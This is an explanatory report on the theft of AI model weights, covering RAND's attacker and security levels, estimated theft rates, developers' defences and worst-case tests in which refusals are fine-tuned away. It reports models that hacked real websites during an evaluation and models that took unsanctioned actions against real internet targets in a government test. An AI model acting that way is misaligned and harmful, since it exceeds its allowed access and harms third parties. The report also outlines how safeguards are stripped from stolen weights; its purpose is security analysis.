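# Weight theft and precaution at the end of AI training

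## What model weights are and why theft can act as a release

A trained AI model is a file of numbers called weights, which are set during training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model with modest code and enough computing power. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, while others keep them on their own servers and sell access to the model. Many companies' safety policies concentrate their checks just before a public release, which makes sense if outsiders can get a model only when its developer releases it. But a state or criminal group can also get a dangerous model by stealing its weights, without anyone deciding to release it. Developers and those who oversee them therefore face the question of whether release-level precautions (the tests, reviews, sign-offs and safeguards that a developer requires before a release) should begin as soon as training ends.

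The question of theft also applies to models that never go on sale. On 14 August 2026 Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, published a report on the risks of its systems that described an internal model called "Model 2". According to Axios, in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, it appears to be stronger than Claude Mythos 5, then the company's top model. Anthropic's staff use both models "heavily" for coding, generating data and agentic work, meaning long tasks in which a model operates software tools by itself. Anthropic wrote that it had no current plans to release Model 2 externally, and it told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it does not intend to release.

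How much stronger Model 2 is than Mythos 5 depends on the measure. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) cites a test of how well a model can stand in for Anthropic's own researchers, on which Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. On a broad index of capability, Model 2 led by only 1.5 points, which thezvi equates with about a month of progress and suspects is an underestimate. It is also unclear why Anthropic is holding the model back. It may be too specialised to sell or too dangerous to release, or Anthropic may not want to speed up its rivals. The reason would make little difference to a thief. Anthropic's staff already rely on Model 2's weights daily, and a precaution that starts at release would never protect those weights if the model stays unreleased.

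### From training to a file

A large language model is a mathematical function, $f(x; w)$. The input $x$ is text converted to numbers, and $w$ is the model's weights, billions of them in a large model. The output is a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. To write an answer, the computer picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the function again.

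Training is the search for a good $w$. The computer predicts the next token in a piece of real text, measures the error $L$, works out which way each weight would have to move to shrink that error, and moves them all a little:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \nabla L(w)$$

Here $\eta$ sets the size of the step. After a very large number of these steps, and further rounds that shape the model's behaviour, the developer stops and keeps the resulting weights. In this report, training ends when a complete and usable set of weights exists, whether or not anyone outside the company may use it.

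Producing $w$ is very expensive and using it is cheap. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (2024), Nevo, who directs the Meselson Center at RAND, an American research institute, cited estimated training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. He put the cost of running a large language model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that rate, GPT-4's training bill would pay for more than fifteen trillion tokens. A thief also needs some skill in machine learning and may have to work out the model's exact architecture, the arrangement of calculations into which the weights fit, but Nevo calls these "fairly small potatoes" beside the cost of making the weights. The prices are two years old, and he expected training costs to keep climbing, which would widen the gap.

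### API release and open-weight release

In an API (application programming interface) release, outsiders send requests to a model that stays on the developer's servers, behind the developer's safeguards. Anthropic (2026), on the web page for its safety policy, lists four layers of these safeguards in a plan from October 2024. Access controls set who may use the model and with which exemptions. Classifiers, which are separate AI models, score each request and answer in real time so that the system can block dangerous ones. Slower monitoring checks the model's answers for threats the classifiers missed. When someone finds a jailbreak, a way of getting round the safeguards, the developer follows a rapid-response procedure to patch the hole and retrain the classifiers.

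None of these four layers is part of $w$. An API user receives something closer to $B(f(A(x); w))$ than to $f(x; w)$, where $A$ screens the input and $B$ screens the output. $A$ and $B$ are separate programs on the developer's machines. A thief who copies $w$ gets $f$ without these filters, and a thief who also copied the filters would have no reason to run them.

A stolen model keeps one safeguard, its training to refuse harmful requests, because that training changes the weights themselves. This gives little protection, since whoever holds the weights can keep training them. The thief can apply the same update rule as the developer, with an error measure that rewards compliance instead of refusal. Nevo treats it as settled that this process, called fine-tuning, can remove trained-in guardrails.

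Much of a model's safety can depend on safeguards outside its weights file, as Anthropic's products show. Anthropic's (2026) system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes them as "two configurations" of one model. Fable 5 is for general use and has added safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5 is available only to invited organisations. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog rud.is, the weights are identical and the two differ in how much the classifiers block. Someone who stole the weights of Fable 5 would therefore also have Mythos 5.

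Server-side safeguards also fail, but a developer can repair them and review what happened. rud.is recounts two such failures from the August report. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a software flaw to get an API key, a password for programs, that gave them access to Anthropic's models, including the restricted Mythos Preview. The access lasted about two weeks, and Anthropic shut it down within 90 minutes of learning of it. The contractors never accessed the weights. In the other failure, from May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 people working for outside vendors used models whose biological classifiers were off. Anthropic later ran a new classifier over the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse. If either group had held the weights, Anthropic could not have shut off their access or searched their transcripts.

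In an open-weight release, the developer gives all this up on purpose by publishing the weights, so anyone can copy, change and run the model. The developer can stop hosting the file but cannot recall the copies.

| | API release | Open-weight release | Theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the weights | The developer | Anyone who wants them | The thief, and anyone the thief supplies |
| Classifiers and monitoring | Run on the developer's servers | Optional for each user | Optional for the thief |
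| Trained-in refusals | Hold until a user finds a jailbreak | Any user can fine-tune them away | The thief can fine-tune them away |
| Ending access | The developer can switch it off | Not possible | Not possible |
| Who knows it has happened | Everyone | Everyone | Possibly only the thief |

Theft therefore resembles an open-weight release far more than an API release, though it can put the model in far fewer hands than publication would. A thief may keep the model private, and a government that stole one for strategic advantage would have good reason to. But whoever stole it wanted it badly enough to break in. Publication also gives the model to people who study its weaknesses and build defences, and it lets the developer choose the date and test beforehand. Theft offers none of these benefits, and the developer may not learn of it for a long time. Nevo cites the SolarWinds attack, in which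 a group that experts link to Russian intelligence hid a back door in a widely used product's software updates and had an estimated 14 months of undetected access to its targets.

### How the idea took shape

The idea that a model can be dangerous before anyone releases it appears in the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk. Anthropic (2023) separated deployment risks, which come from people actively using a model, from containment risks, which come from "merely possessing" one. Its first example of a containment risk was a model that could enable weapons of mass destruction "if stolen and used by a malicious actor". The policy required one set of measures for storing a model's weights and another for using the model. Anthropic judged that merely possessing its models at the time posed no significant risk of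 catastrophe, and it committed to protecting their weights as core intellectual property.

In May 2024, RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, turned concern about weight theft into a security problem that engineers could work on. The report set out what it would take to protect weights from different kinds of thief, and graded both attackers and defences on scales that many later policies borrow. It covered how to stop a theft, but not whether a developer should treat a finished model differently because a theft might succeed.

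*AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025 by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares AI with ordinary products. Cars go through crash tests and medical devices through clinical trials before sale, and this works because the main danger falls on the customer. A powerful AI model can endanger people who are not customers while it is still inside the company, because someone may steal it, employees may secretly misuse it, or the model itself may pursue aims that nobody intended. Testing only before public release does little about any of these threats. Withdrawing a model from a company's API or forbidding staff to use it ends the danger from that use, but, unlike the other two threats, theft remains possible. METR calls training "much less reversible" than deployment because, once a model is trained, "possessing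 the weights imposes risks" even if training goes no further.

The note is an argument and contains no measurements. It relies a good deal on an analogy with dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, where society demands strong security long before anyone uses them. The analogy holds on the most important point, since a pathogen can also escape without anyone deciding to release it. It is weaker on knowledge, because an AI developer has to find out what its model can do and may find out late. Laboratories at the highest biosafety level work with specific organisms that already exist, whereas the higher levels of Anthropic's own scheme, as the company conceded in 2023, covered systems that nobody had yet built.

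METR wanted companies to keep testing models before release, which it considered probably necessary. It also wanted them to forecast what a model will be able to do before training it, test it for dangerous abilities before staff use it widely, if not earlier, and secure their existing weights before building stronger models. Some of this has entered company policy. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* recommends that developers make a strong argument against catastrophic harm both through use of their products and "via theft of model weights".

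### The argument, premise by premise

Put together, the case for early precaution runs as follows.

1. The model could do grave harm if someone ran it without safeguards.
2. Someone can steal its weights.
3. Nobody can undo the theft.
4. Withholding release does not prevent the theft.
5. So a precaution that waits for release comes too late.

The claim about grave harm is part fact and part value. Testers can establish the facts by removing the safeguards and seeing what the model does. In 2023, Anthropic sensibly judged a model by what it could do either immediately or after extra training costing less than 1% of the original, since a thief could afford that too. Deciding how much harm counts as grave, and compared with what, is a value judgment. The 2023 policy used search engines and textbooks as its baseline and excluded other developers' models. Including freely downloadable models may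 change the answer. A post on rud.is offers the untested opinion that GLM 5.3, a Chinese model that is already open, is as capable as Mythos 5. If that is right, stealing Mythos 5 would add little.

The claim that someone can steal the weights is factual, but it depends on how likely an attempt is to succeed. According to rud.is, Anthropic concedes that its protections are not designed to stop state attackers or sophisticated insiders, and that the same is true of every leading developer. It is much less certain that ordinary criminals could steal the weights.

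The claim that nobody can undo the theft is also factual and, for the copy itself, close to certain. The danger from the copy can fade, however, as similar models become openly available or defences catch up. The interviewer Luisa Rodriguez asked Nevo whether a stolen model loses its value once better ones appear. He answered that it depends on the purpose. The loss of value matters somewhat for economic rivalry, but a better model elsewhere changes nothing for someone who wants to do "something terrible" with the stolen one. He seems right about this, but his answer does not cover the case where the world has meanwhile learned to defend itself.

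A model can be stolen even if its developer withholds release, and the argument requires only that. Withholding release may still change the odds of theft. METR grants that keeping a model's existence secret gives some protection, and a model that serves the public probably has to run in more places. But according to rud.is's summary of the August report, Anthropic expects that closing off legitimate routes to a model's abilities makes stealing the weights comparatively more attractive.

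Even if all four premises are true, they do not establish what a developer should do. A developer could accept them and still wait, reasoning that theft is unlikely and early precautions are expensive. The words "too late" add the judgement that the developer should act while it can still help, even before it knows that any harm will come.

### Acting before proof

That judgement is a form of precautionary reasoning, familiar from environmental policy, which holds that when a possible harm is grave and irreversible, lack of proof is no reason to put off preventing it. A developer that takes precautions over a model that proves harmless, or that nobody tries to steal, loses time and money but can relax the measures later, whereas one that wrongly waits cannot undo the harm. Waiting for evidence is usually sensible because one can act on it when it arrives, but with stolen weights the first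 clear evidence may be the harm itself. Testing does not always settle the matter in advance either. Anthropic reported less confidence than before in its assessment of how far its models are speeding up AI research because, as Axios quotes it, its most concrete task-based evaluations "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities".

Without limits, precautionary reasoning would justify almost any measure against almost any imaginable disaster, so it needs some estimate of how likely the harm is. Precaution can also create grave risks. Anthropic argues in its 2026 policy that if one developer pauses while others continue with weak protections, the careless ones set the pace and the world may end up less safe. This is a serious objection to halting work on a model because someone might steal it. It is a much weaker objection to testing the model before staff use it widely or guarding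 its weights more closely, since a developer can do both without letting less careful developers take the lead.

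## Estimating how likely it is that the weights will be stolen

Nobody has measured how often model weights are stolen, so a developer that wants to weigh the risk when training ends has to estimate it from who might try, how well its defences would hold against them, and how often comparable attempts have succeeded. The evidence is decent for criminals but poor for intelligence services, which are harder to stop.

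### Attackers and the defences that would stop them

The usual vocabulary comes from a RAND report by Nevo and colleagues (2024). They sorted attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, according to the money, expertise, staff, infrastructure and existing access behind them. They then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the class of attack that a system can probably withstand.

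| Operational capacity | Who mounts such attacks | Level that probably withstands them |
|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | Hobbyist hackers, and more experienced ones who attack at random | SL1 |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | Professional hackers working alone, and capable groups when the target is a low priority | SL2 |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Leading criminal groups, well-funded terrorist organisations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
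| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | Many intelligence agencies and leading state-sponsored groups | SL4 |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | The most capable states, on the few targets they want most | SL5 |

The classes describe operations, so one country can appear in two rows. According to RAND, the top states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but mount OC5 operations only rarely. An OC5 operation can involve up to about 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, who spend years and up to $1 billion on one target. A government would not spend that much to save the $78 million that GPT-4 reportedly cost to train, but it might for a model that cost billions or one whose abilities it could not otherwise get soon enough. For most finished models, OC4 looks like the more realistic state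 threat.

A single ranking of attackers by capacity suits hackers better than insiders. Each class is defined as having all the capacities of the classes below it, but a disgruntled employee with no money may have access that a rich criminal syndicate lacks. RAND put both in OC3 because defending against either costs about the same, even though the necessary measures only partly overlap. A developer that claims SL3 therefore has to stop both outside criminals and its own staff.

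### Where RAND's estimates come from

RAND listed 38 "attack vectors", meaning routes that bring an attacker closer to the weights, in nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
- compromising existing credentials
- undermining the access-control system
- bypassing the main security system altogether
- attacks specific to AI
- unusual access to data or networks
- unauthorised physical access
- attacks through suppliers
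- human intelligence, which means working through people inside or close to the organisation

Strong protection against one category of attack doesn't protect against the others, so the likelihood of theft may depend on the category a developer defends least well. The list also includes distillation, which means training a new model on another model's outputs without taking its weights.

RAND listed an attack vector if it found evidence that someone had used the vector in a real attack, if most of the experts who commented on the vector thought it new but likely, or if several experts testified that attackers had used it, even though no public evidence existed. Outsiders can't easily check private testimony, but without it the list would have missed much of what states do.

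The researchers then asked how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker, on a scale from 1 (low) to 5 (high). They interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies, six government security specialists and six people from the security industry. The experts gave scores, commented on tentative averages, and in some cases debated the scores in workshops. Most commented on fewer than half of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to focus on the scores they thought were wrong. RAND describes the final figures as a "center of mass" of opinion, not as mathematical averages.

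The scores are expert judgement, and nobody has tested them against a count of real attempts. If an expert called an attack infeasible for some class of attacker, but attackers of that class had already carried it out, RAND disregarded the expert. This was sensible, but it mostly corrects experts who underestimate attackers, because it is very hard to prove that an attack is infeasible.

Criminals and states differ most clearly on eight of the 38 vectors, where the experts gave OC1 to OC3 a score of 1 and OC4 or OC5 a higher score. Roughly a fifth of the routes are therefore probably open only to states. RAND judged many of the others to be widely accessible, some more widely than many security specialists realise. RAND also used the scores to help set its security levels. It generally placed a defence in the lowest level whose matching attackers could feasibly use the attack that the defence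 stops.

Reading a score as the chance of losing the weights would be a mistake, for reasons that pull in opposite directions. Three features make the scores look too high for a leading AI developer:

- The assumed victim is an average technology company with only widely available security, about SL1.
- An attack counts as successful if it directly helps a thief towards the weights, even if several more steps remain.
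- Each score describes the most capable attacker in its class.

On the other side, a score covers one operation, and a developer may face many. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each attempt to steal the weights has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, because a defence that stops the first may also stop the rest, so this figure is an upper guide. It still shows why the failure of any one attack should not reassure a developer.

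RAND also thought that its assessments might understate the threat. Capable states probably have methods unknown to outside experts. They also reuse their existing tools, so an attack costs them much less than it would cost a newcomer. The experts agreed fairly well about OC1 to OC3 and much less about OC4 and OC5. They agreed about digital break-ins but differed widely over physical access, suppliers and human intelligence. On attacks specific to AI, most agreed only that the uncertainty was large. A developer can therefore rely on RAND's judgement that a given measure would keep criminals out, but should be much less confident in its judgements about states.

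RAND also assumed, for the most part, that a foreign service would be trying to copy the weights secretly, which limits who can use its scores. It warned that developers would have a significantly harder time in countries whose own intelligence services have a history of using state power against targets at home.

### The defences of OpenAI and Anthropic

ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) summarizes a Financial Times report of 4 December 2026 that security assessments put both OpenAI and Anthropic "at or slightly below" level three on RAND's scale. Going by the table above, the two companies can probably stop most criminals but not a determined intelligence agency.

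The sourcing is thin. The newspaper relied on two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Reuters, in a story carried by Daily Sabah, said it could not verify the report independently and got no immediate comment from either company. Neither account names the assessors. Anthropic reportedly objected that RAND had no access to its systems. If that is right and the ratings came from outside the company, they may reflect what informed people know about its defences more than any test of them.

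In The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026), Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied security at OpenAI and Anthropic, says the companies are "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, says that they "could do a lot more" and that governments should require them to. Her view is not wholly independent of RAND's scale, since RAND thanks her among the experts who contributed to its report.

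The companies' replies, as reported by ProtoThema, did little to settle the matter because neither included a rating of its own. OpenAI said it used many layers of protection, including AI tools, and Anthropic said that countering advanced state-backed threats would take more investment and cooperation with government.

Better evidence on Anthropic comes from its own documents. The limits that Anthropic conceded in its August 2026 report appear in more exact terms in its first Risk Report, of February 2026. The company's stronger tier of safeguards, called ASL-3, aims to protect weights against most attackers, with these exceptions:

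- state-sponsored programmes that specifically target the company
- about ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing that can build new attacks from unknown software flaws
- sophisticated insiders, meaning people who have lasting access to the systems that process the weights or can request temporary access

The exception for insiders matters to the disputed rating because RAND's SL3 covers insider threats, while Anthropic's programme covers only unsophisticated ones. An employee with routine access to the weights and a grudge falls inside OC3 but outside Anthropic's scope. By the company's own description, then, its target is somewhat below full SL3, which is close to what the unnamed sources told the Financial Times. The scope describes only what Anthropic aims to stop. In practice, Anthropic might also stop some insiders outside that scope, or fail to stop some criminals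 within it.

The February report lists ten controls. Anthropic requires a second employee to approve access to the weights, lets only pre-approved software run on staff devices, and makes privileged accounts log in again every hour. It also limits how fast data can leave sensitive systems, which works because the files are so large. At illustrative rates, copying a two-terabyte model would take under six hours at 100 megabytes a second but 23 days at one megabyte a second, during which someone might notice. The limit doesn't stop a thief who gets physical access to a storage device, so guards and locks are needed too.

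Outsiders can't easily judge how well these controls work. rud.is counts the same ten in the August report and notes that Anthropic redacted caveats on six of them without saying which. It is reasonable to hide weaknesses from would-be thieves, but as a result readers can't tell strong controls from nominal ones. Anthropic can't inspect its rivals' systems either, so its claim that they share its weakness against states is much better evidence about its own security than about theirs.

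Anthropic's protections may also depend on companies that it does not run. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that corporate espionage teams at Amazon and Google, whose data centres run Claude, could extract its weights "without too much difficulty". Anthropic's safety policy promises protection against corporate espionage, so it concludes that the company is probably breaking this promise. The paper infers the weakness from standard data-centre practice, and concedes that such a theft would carry great business and reputational risk. RAND's scores reflect an attacker's willingness as well as its ability, so a cloud company with billions at stake would score low. The access would matter more if a foreign intelligence service recruited someone who already had it.

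These weaknesses exist before release, which matters for the timing of precautions. RAND's benchmarks cover five settings in which a developer must protect a model, and three of them (training, research and internal deployment) can come before any customer uses it. A public service has to stay online, which makes a model harder to isolate, but Anthropic's staff already use Model 2 heavily every day. thezvi argues that it would be "extremely bad" if someone stole that model, and he criticises Anthropic for protecting it only at the ASL-3 standard.

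### Leaks, break-ins and a near miss

The International AI Safety Report, which an international group of experts writes for governments, found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. The incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 do not change this, and the December press coverage of the two companies' defences describes a weakness but no theft.

The finding depends on what counts as theft, because at least two sets of weights have leaked. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week someone had posted a copy publicly online. In January 2024 the head of Mistral, a French developer, confirmed that a model circulating online was a leaked version of one of the company's models, and blamed an employee of a customer with early access. RAND cites both leaks and counts at least one case, "and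 arguably two", in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

In both cases, the leaked copy came from outsiders to whom the developer had given the weights. The leaks are good evidence that sharing weights with partners is risky, even when the developer calls the arrangement limited. They don't help much in estimating the likelihood of a break-in, because a model that never leaves its developer's servers can't leak this way.

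Thieves have also broken into AI companies without reaching the weights, as far as anyone has disclosed. In 2022 Microsoft confirmed that a hacking group called Lapsus$ had stolen some of its source code. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details of its technology from employees' discussions, but had not reached the systems where the company builds its models. The public learned of that break-in more than a year after it happened, so a count of known thefts may leave out recent ones.

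The contractors who used Mythos Preview without permission in April 2026 took no weights either, but the episode is evidence about detection. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip, and the route had been open for several weeks. The company's first Risk Report, published two months earlier, did not consider risk from the platforms that the contractors used.

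Anthropic was also slow to detect a problem in tests of its own models. thezvi points out that the models had unintended open access to the internet on 141,006 occasions during an evaluation, and in three incidents hacked real websites. Anthropic did not notice until events at OpenAI prompted a large review of past records. Monitoring models for misbehavior is different from guarding weights against thieves, so the failure does not carry over directly, but it does make it harder to assume that a leading developer would spot something unusual at once.

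Organisations that spend more on security than any AI company have also lost their secrets. RAND's examples include American intelligence agencies, the Iranian nuclear programme, Google and Microsoft. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

### Inferring a rate from zero known thefts

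A clean record is evidence, but a short one is weak evidence, and simple arithmetic shows how weak. Suppose five developers have each held weights worth stealing for three years, which makes 15 developer-years, and suppose that nobody has stolen any. If the chance of theft in each developer-year were $p$, the chance of a clean record would be $(1-p)^{15}$. The largest $p$ that the record does not rule out at 95% confidence is the one that would produce a clean record only 5% of the time:

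$$(1-p)^{15} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/15} \approx 0.18$$

Fifteen years without a theft are compatible with a yearly risk of up to about 18% for each developer. If the risk were higher, the chance of seeing no theft in 15 years would be less than one in twenty.

The calculation assumes that every theft becomes known immediately. If only half of all thefts ever become known, the 18% limit applies only to that half, and the total can be twice as large. Delays also raise the limit. If a theft typically takes two years to become known, the last two years of each developer's record contain almost no information, and only five of the 15 developer-years count. The result also depends on how one classifies the LLaMA leak.

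| Assumption | Highest yearly risk the record allows (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| No thefts, and every theft would be known at once | 18% |
| The LLaMA leak counts as one theft | 28% |
| Only half of thefts ever become known | 36% |
| Thefts take two years to surface, so five developer-years count | 45% |

These figures are upper limits rather than best guesses, since the record is also compatible with a risk of one in a thousand. Someone who started with no opinion, treating every value of $p$ as equally likely, would arrive at an average of $1/17$, or about 6% a year, after 15 clean years. Few security specialists start with no opinion, so the 6% is mainly a reference point from which a developer can argue for a higher or lower figure.

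The estimate also has to cover the whole exposure period, which runs from the end of training until models of similar ability are openly available or defences have caught up. Over two years, a yearly risk of 18% grows to 33%, 6% to about 11%, and 1% to about 2%.

A developer can do better by estimating each class of attacker separately and then checking the result against the record. Let $a_i$ be the number of serious attempts that attackers of class $i$ make each year, and $s_i$ the chance that one of them succeeds against the developer's actual defences. The expected number of thefts per year is

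$$\lambda = \sum_i a_i s_i$$

and the chance of at least one theft in a year is $1-e^{-\lambda}$. Take a developer near SL3, with numbers invented for illustration. Criminal groups make ten serious attempts a year, each with a 0.5% chance of success, which contributes 0.05. States make two, each with a 10% chance, which contributes 0.2. The total is 0.25, or a 22% chance of theft in a year. States account for four fifths of it, although they make a sixth of the attempts.

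A rate of 0.25 thefts per developer-year is consistent with the record of no known thefts in 15 developer-years if most state thefts stay secret. If every theft became known, that rate would give only about a 2% chance of such a record, and the guess would look too high. But criminal thefts are probably more likely to become known than state thefts. A criminal group has to make money from what it stole, by selling it or threatening to publish it, and either tends to expose the theft. An intelligence service gains most by keeping quiet. If every criminal theft but only a quarter of state thefts became known, the expected number of known thefts over the 15 developer-years would be 1.5, and the chance of seeing none would be about 22%, which is too high to reject the guess.

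The absence of known thefts therefore limits the plausible probability of criminal theft, but hardly limits that of theft by states. In RAND's interviews, experts likewise agreed about criminals and disagreed about states. The state estimate will depend on judgements about motive and defences, and a developer that reports one combined number should show how much of it comes from states. Anyone judging the developer's decision can then ask what number of attempts and chance of success the state estimate is based on, instead of arguing about the total.

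Pooling developers has its own drawback, because the formula treats a small company with a modest model and a leading company with the world's best model as equally attractive targets, and a thief would not. A developer whose new model is the most capable in the world should expect more theft attempts than developers have faced on average. Past years in which no one stole weaker models are therefore little evidence about its own risk.

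### Attackers with AI tools

RAND's scores describe what was feasible in 2024, and RAND warned that some could change substantially. AI itself has been the quickest source of change. RAND classes attackers by their staff, expertise and money, and an AI system that does skilled work cheaply lets a small group act like a larger one.

According to Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" that used to separate well-resourced state operations from individuals. The report covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. CyberScoop describes two that Anthropic linked to the criminal group ShinyHunters. In one, the attackers started with a supplier and, in about 34 hours, stole more than 2,100 access tokens for the cloud accounts of over 40 companies. Anthropic wrote that AI agents did nearly all the work. In the other, attackers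 went from one stolen developer credential to full control of a victim's cloud environment in about three hours.

Anthropic has a commercial interest here because it sells the models and the safeguards, and it can describe only the misuse that it found. Its cases also involve companies in general, and a developer with SL3 defences should be a harder target. But the attacks' speed and low cost are still relevant to a developer's estimate. Many defences only delay an attacker until someone can respond, and a three-hour attack may be over before anyone has read the alert. Cheaper attacks also lead to more attempts. If AI allowed criminals to make fifty serious attempts a year instead of ten, with the same 0.5% chance each, their contribution in the example above would grow from 0.05 to 0.25, which is more than the states contribute.

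Anthropic found misuse of its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models but none of its stronger models, Fable and Mythos, which have tighter safeguards against cyberattacks. rud.is reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran Mythos 5 and other models with such safeguards off and with internet access. In 10 of 122 runs of one challenge, the models took unsanctioned action against real targets on the internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 separate actions. In the most serious, an attempted attack through open-source software, the model picked the wrong target. The test was not an attempt to steal weights, and most runs produced no such actions, but it is direct evidence that a model of this class will carry out parts of an intrusion by itself for someone who can switch off its safeguards. A thief who stole such weights could use them to attack the next developer.

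Defenders have the same tools, as OpenAI's remark about its own AI defences suggests, and in principle they could gain more from them than attackers do. Anthropic does not expect this in the near term. According to rud.is's summary of the August report, the company expects its models' abilities to improve faster than defences mature, so that motivated attackers will be able to do more than it can reliably stop. It also expects to have more to defend as it adds computing capacity from providers whose security varies. Anthropic has the best view of its own systems, and it forecasts higher risk even though admitting this does not help it commercially.

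The potential gain from stealing weights is changing too. In the week of the Financial Times report, the US National Security Agency called undisclosed discoveries by AI companies a "significant threat" to encryption, though it and other American officials said in a joint statement that the risk was neither immediate nor widespread. A model that can find weaknesses in encryption would be very valuable to an intelligence service, particularly one that has been storing other countries' encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later. RAND made its estimates of willingness before any model could plausibly find such weaknesses.

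This makes past years without a known theft less informative. A developer that thinks attackers have changed in the past year should drop the earlier years from the calculation. With five developers, that leaves five developer-years without a known theft and a ceiling of 45%, even if every theft is discovered immediately. An estimate made at the end of training should therefore be dated, and a stronger model, from the developer or a rival, is a reason to redo it.

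## Judging what a thief could do with the model

How much a theft matters depends on what the thief can do with the model afterwards. A thief runs the model without the developer's filters and can retrain it in private for months, so tests of the customer product are a poor guide. A better approach is to test the model as if its weights were being released openly. Testers remove the safeguards, do what a competent adversary would do to make the model more dangerous, and measure the result.

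### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI researchers ran such a test on gpt-oss-120b before the company published its weights, and reported it in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). Developers of other open models had mostly reported how often their models refused unsafe requests, and the researchers objected that attackers can change the refusal rate.

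They imagined an attacker who had technical skill, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but could not train such a model from scratch. This description fits a weight thief quite well, because someone who could train an equally good model would have less reason to steal one, and someone without skill or money would probably not get past the developer's defences.

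The researchers first used reinforcement learning to remove the model's refusals, rewarding it during training for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, while the model kept its scores on general tests. For biology, they then trained it to search the web as it reasoned and gave it specialist data, including laboratory protocols with errors that another model had inserted for it to find. For cybersecurity, they gave it a command line and 264 "capture the flag" challenges, hacking puzzles that involve finding a hidden piece of text, and blocked websites that held the solutions.

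The training helped a good deal in biology. On long written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the ordinary model scored about 0% because it refused to answer, while the retrained one beat an expert baseline of 20%. The retrained model still fell short of experts at finding errors in protocols. It scored one point higher than o3, a stronger closed model from OpenAI, on one of OpenAI's own tests and lower on the others. In tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risk, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528, a leading open Chinese model.

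In cybersecurity the training brought no clear gain, and every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. On five simulated networks, all the models failed completely unless the researchers gave them hints. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 tries at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75% of them. They thought so many tries would deter an attacker who wanted to stay unnoticed on a live system, but might be feasible for one searching for flaws in a private copy of software. A thief with the weights could make those tries without the developer seeing them.

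According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach "High" capability in either field. In biology, "High" means a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. METR (2025) reviewed the method from outside but did not assess the model's overall abilities or judge whether OpenAI should publish the weights.

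The detailed results are more useful for judging theft than the overall verdict, which applies to one model from 2025. Most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and adding a browser, which a thief could do without specialist data. In cybersecurity, the model mostly failed for general reasons, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on promising ideas. Specialist training did not fix these problems, but a more capable model may not have them. A determined attacker could do at least this well, and possibly better, because the researchers used fairly small datasets and simple tools and did not put back the biological texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the training data.

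### Mythos 5 and Astra

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI reported on much stronger models but made less effort to imitate an attacker. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 measures the model against two thresholds. A model has "CB-1" capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It has "CB-2" capabilities if it can replace the scarce experts a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop new weapons.

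For many of the tests, Anthropic used an earlier, "helpful-only" version of the model with its refusal training removed. Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1. On a test of practical virology questions, the model scored 0.56, compared with an expert average of 0.221.

The judgement on CB-2 was harder. The strongest evidence that the model had reached it came from a harmless exercise in protecting rice from an engineered disease. Six biologists with doctorates, three of them specialists in plant disease, each spent 16 hours working with an expert in using language models. Two of the three non-specialist teams beat all three specialist teams on scientific quality and feasibility. The graders estimated that the teams' plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days to produce without AI. The sample was small, and the teams had help that many thieves would lack, but the result is what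 one would expect if the model could replace some specialist knowledge.

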